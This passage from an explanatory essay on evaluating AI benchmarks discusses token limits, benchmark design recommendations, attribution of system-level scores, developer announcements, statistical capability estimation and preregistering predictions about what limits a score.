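A token limit can hide inefficiency in the same way. Suppose a new harness raises an agent's use from 60,000 tokens per task to the limit of 100,000, and its score falls from 80% to 72%. The score has dropped by a tenth, but the agent now uses about 139,000 tokens per solved task instead of 75,000, which is again 85% more. Wasted tokens may not affect the score at all until the agent reaches the limit, and then a little more waste can lower it sharply.

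Heiser also warns against testing competitors' products carelessly. One published paper used his own system as the competitor, and it did worse than he thought it should. He suspects the researchers had left on its debugging option, which slows it down massively, but they hadn't described their set-up, so he couldn't be sure.

### Eight recommendations for benchmark designers

The checks so far apply to a test that already exists. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how researchers design tests in the first place. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. Their eight recommendations are:

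| Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | say what the definition leaves out and measure its parts separately |
| Measure only that | control for other skills, such as writing answers in a strict format |
| Use representative items | sample from the whole range of the task and check the items' quality |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | explain the changes and compare scores on the old and new versions |
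| Prepare for contamination | test for it and keep some items back |
| Compare models statistically | report the sample size and the uncertainty of each main score |
| Analyse the errors | check whether common failures come from some other skill |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | explain why the tasks and scoring suit the thing being measured |

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity, though a suggestion that the design captured what users want was enough to count. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were for something that researchers define in different ways. About a fifth required answers in a structured format that can be hard for models to produce.

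These figures depend on human judgement. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing them at a conference, including several of the most widely quoted ones.

Bean and colleagues apply their list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Its designers wanted to measure reasoning, but a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic. The designers gave their own model a calculator, but later testers might not. Bean and colleagues suggest letting a model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and having the grader work it out. This builds accurate calculation into the benchmark, so every tester removes the same confound. They would also rate how much reading and how much reasoning each problem needs, which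 would show whether a weak score comes mainly from the wordy problems.

### Putting the right name on a score

To find out what limited a score, a reader needs to know which system produced it. According to *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, GPT-5.5 scores 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 57.2%. Pro is the same model with tools and extra computation running in parallel, but leaderboards list both as "GPT-5.5". Anyone who saw the two scores a month apart might think the model had improved by almost 16 points.

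The gap reflects at least two changes, so it doesn't show whether the tools or the extra computation mattered more. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability* also reports a pilot audit of 26 entries on 11 benchmarks, which found that undisclosed combinations of this kind were pervasive. The paper proposes adjusting scores for the computation used. That would help, but a fixed budget can determine the ranking, as on AlgoTune. Publishing scores at several budgets would let readers see whether the ranking changes with the budget.

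In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and acknowledges that consistent practices for evaluating AI are only beginning to emerge. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice and asks testers to qualify their claims.

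In a comment, researchers at Princeton University recommend reporting how much results vary between runs of the same task, and how they change when testers reword the instructions or rearrange the data. They ran 14 leading models more than 500 times in all, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. They consider transcripts a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety. The most common violations in the τ-bench transcripts were wrong charges and refunds, which an accuracy score doesn't show. The researchers also advise stating whether a person will supervise the agent, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for an agent that works alone.

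The Network based its advice on NIST's draft. It recommends that testers record the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the test code, and keep the full logs. The advice doesn't cover interpreting results, the step where a tester would say what limited the score. It also leaves agent tests to other documents, including METR's example protocol and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

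### What developers put in their announcements

Most people first see a score in a company's announcement. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, 63.2% of which appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases analysed. A reader comparing two new models therefore often can't find a benchmark that both announcements mention.

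Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the releases that featured it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI changed its label from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". This inconsistency goes against the first of the eight recommendations and makes a limiting factor hard to define. For instance, a slow code editor might be a fair part of a programming test but a confound in a reasoning test.

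Baack and colleagues argue that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after the report. Developers therefore didn't abandon the test, but this is weak evidence that they ignored the criticism. Nearly half the year remained, and the test was new and still spreading, so many late mentions would be expected anyway.

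The study covers announcements but not model cards, the longer technical documents where developers are more likely to describe token limits and harnesses. Developers may therefore report these details better than the announcements suggest. But journalists and customers are much more likely to read the announcements.

Independent leaderboards avoid some of these problems but can introduce others. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's general-purpose harness removes differences between developers' set-ups, but it also kept many τ-bench conversations from reaching the grader. Checking what share of the attempts had been graded would have exposed the fault, and this takes little effort compared with running the models.

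### Estimating a capability from many benchmarks

If single benchmarks are unreliable, combining many might give a better estimate. Kearns (2025) tries to do this statistically in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Psychologists have long inferred traits such as personality from patterns in people's answers, and other researchers had already applied these methods to language models. Kearns found that the methods often end up measuring model size. Large models do better than small ones at almost everything, so scores in mathematics and reading rise together even if the two tests have nothing else in common.

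His solution is to include size in the calculation. Reduced to a single capability, the idea looks like this:

$$c_i = \alpha \log N_i + u_i, \qquad y_{ij} = \lambda_j c_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of parameters in model $i$, and $c_i is its capability, which depends on size and on everything else, $u_i$. Its score on benchmark $j$ is $y_{ij}$, $\lambda_j$ measures how closely that benchmark follows the capability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is measurement error. The full method estimates several capabilities at once.

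Kearns fitted it to a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. It described the scores better than the psychologists' method and predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than a rival method from computer science. A benchmark with a small $\lambda_j$ would deserve a closer look, because its scores are only weakly related to those of other tests that are supposed to measure the same thing.

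The method is less useful for finding a shared bottleneck. Kearns expects the problems of individual benchmarks to average out over many measurements, but errors average out only if they are independent. If one harness cuts off long answers on every mathematics test in the collection, the scores will be consistent and the estimated capability will include the effect of the cut-off. Testers would still have to raise the limit and see whether the scores change. The calculation also requires each model's size, which companies often keep secret.

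### A model statement

A limiting-factor statement can be short. For the invoice test, it might read:

> The model found the double payment in 40 of 200 tasks (20%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 26%). It ran once per task in the company's own harness, at high reasoning effort, with scanned invoices and a limit of 50 steps. An agent that always names the largest invoice scores 6%, and a bookkeeper solved all 200 tasks from the same scans. Misread scans and the step limit together held the model's score down. Accurate text alone raised it to 25%, a limit of 200 steps alone to 30%, and both together to 80%. Before these runs, the testers predicted more than 60% with both changes and less than 40% with either one alone. They don't know what caused the 40 failures that remained with both changes. The 20% is a fair estimate of how this product handles similar scans within 50 steps, but it doesn't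 show that the model is unable to match payments to invoices.

The second paragraph gives all four scores, so readers can calculate the interaction themselves. Without the sentence about the remaining failures, readers might assume that the testers had explained everything.

### Cost, customers and fair comparison

Ablations cost money, which is why ARC Prize didn't retest its early models. But several of the steps are cheap, since a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing to run and the transcripts already exist. Large effects also take few tasks to detect. If a repair raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, a sample of 20 tasks will show about 16 successes instead of 4, which is unlikely to be luck. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take roughly 1,100 tasks in each run, or fewer if the testers compare the runs task by task. A tester with little money can therefore look only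 for big bottlenecks. When there are two, fixing one may not raise the score while the other remains, so it makes sense to start by removing every suspected limit at once on a small sample. The Network considers it an open question what testers with few resources should do first.

Customers buy the whole product, so any report should put the whole product's score first, as the model statement does. For a firm that has scanned invoices and a 50-step limit, 20% is the right number. The diagnosis is still useful to that firm, because it can pay for 200 steps and avoid investing in better scanning alone, which would be a poor investment. People also use such scores to judge what the underlying model can do, and for that they need the rest of the report.

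The Network separates how a model produces its answers from how testers grade them, so tuning the set-up for each model need not ruin a comparison between models. Grading should always be the same. Prompts and settings should be the same when testing how models respond to a particular prompt, but they can differ when testing what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

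It is still hard to tune every model equally well. A developer knows its own model better than its competitors' models, and even an honest tester can overlook a setting that hurts a model's performance, much like a debugging option left on. One way around this is to let each developer propose settings, within the same cost limit, and have an independent tester run them on tasks that none of the developers has seen. The tester can then publish these results next to those from common settings.

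### Can a bottleneck excuse any failure?

The most serious objection is that a model's defenders can always find another excuse. If accurate text doesn't raise the score, they can blame the step limit. If more steps don't raise it either, they can blame the prompt, the tools or the provider. No score could then count against the model, and the idea of a limiting factor would predict nothing because it could explain any result.

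Trying many excuses will also produce some that seem to work. Suppose the testers try ten useless repairs, and each has a 5% chance of producing a significant gain by luck. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

If they report only the successful one, readers will see a convincing ablation of a problem that never existed.

Testers can guard against both problems by writing down their predictions first. The Network calls this preregistration and considers it best practice. Under its approach, testers document and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model. A useful prediction includes the suspected limiting factor, the change the testers will make, the score they expect and the scores that would prove them wrong. In the invoice test, for example, they might have predicted, "Misreading is the main problem,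 so accurate text will raise the score above 60%." That prediction would have been wrong, since accurate text alone gave 25%, and the testers would have had to report the failure along with their later success.

The later prediction was that the score would be above 60% with both changes and below 40% with either one alone. That is much harder to satisfy by accident. If the model couldn't match payments to invoices, the score would have stayed low even with both changes. If only one of the two limits had mattered, removing that one would have been enough to raise it.

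Testers can make a prediction stricter by also saying where a repair should make no difference. If misreading is the problem, accurate text should help with blurred scans but not with clean ones that the model already reads correctly. A gain on both would suggest the text was helping in some other way, for example by making the invoices easier to search. Likewise, extra steps shouldn't help with tasks the model already finished in 20 steps.

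Predicting scores in advance also limits how a defender of the model can explain a low score afterwards. If the score had stayed at 30% with accurate text and 200 steps, nobody could still have blamed the scans or the step limit, and the case that the model can't match payments would have been much stronger. Anyone who suspects a third bottleneck behind the 40 tasks that the model failed with both repairs should name it, and predict the score without it, before anyone reruns those tasks.
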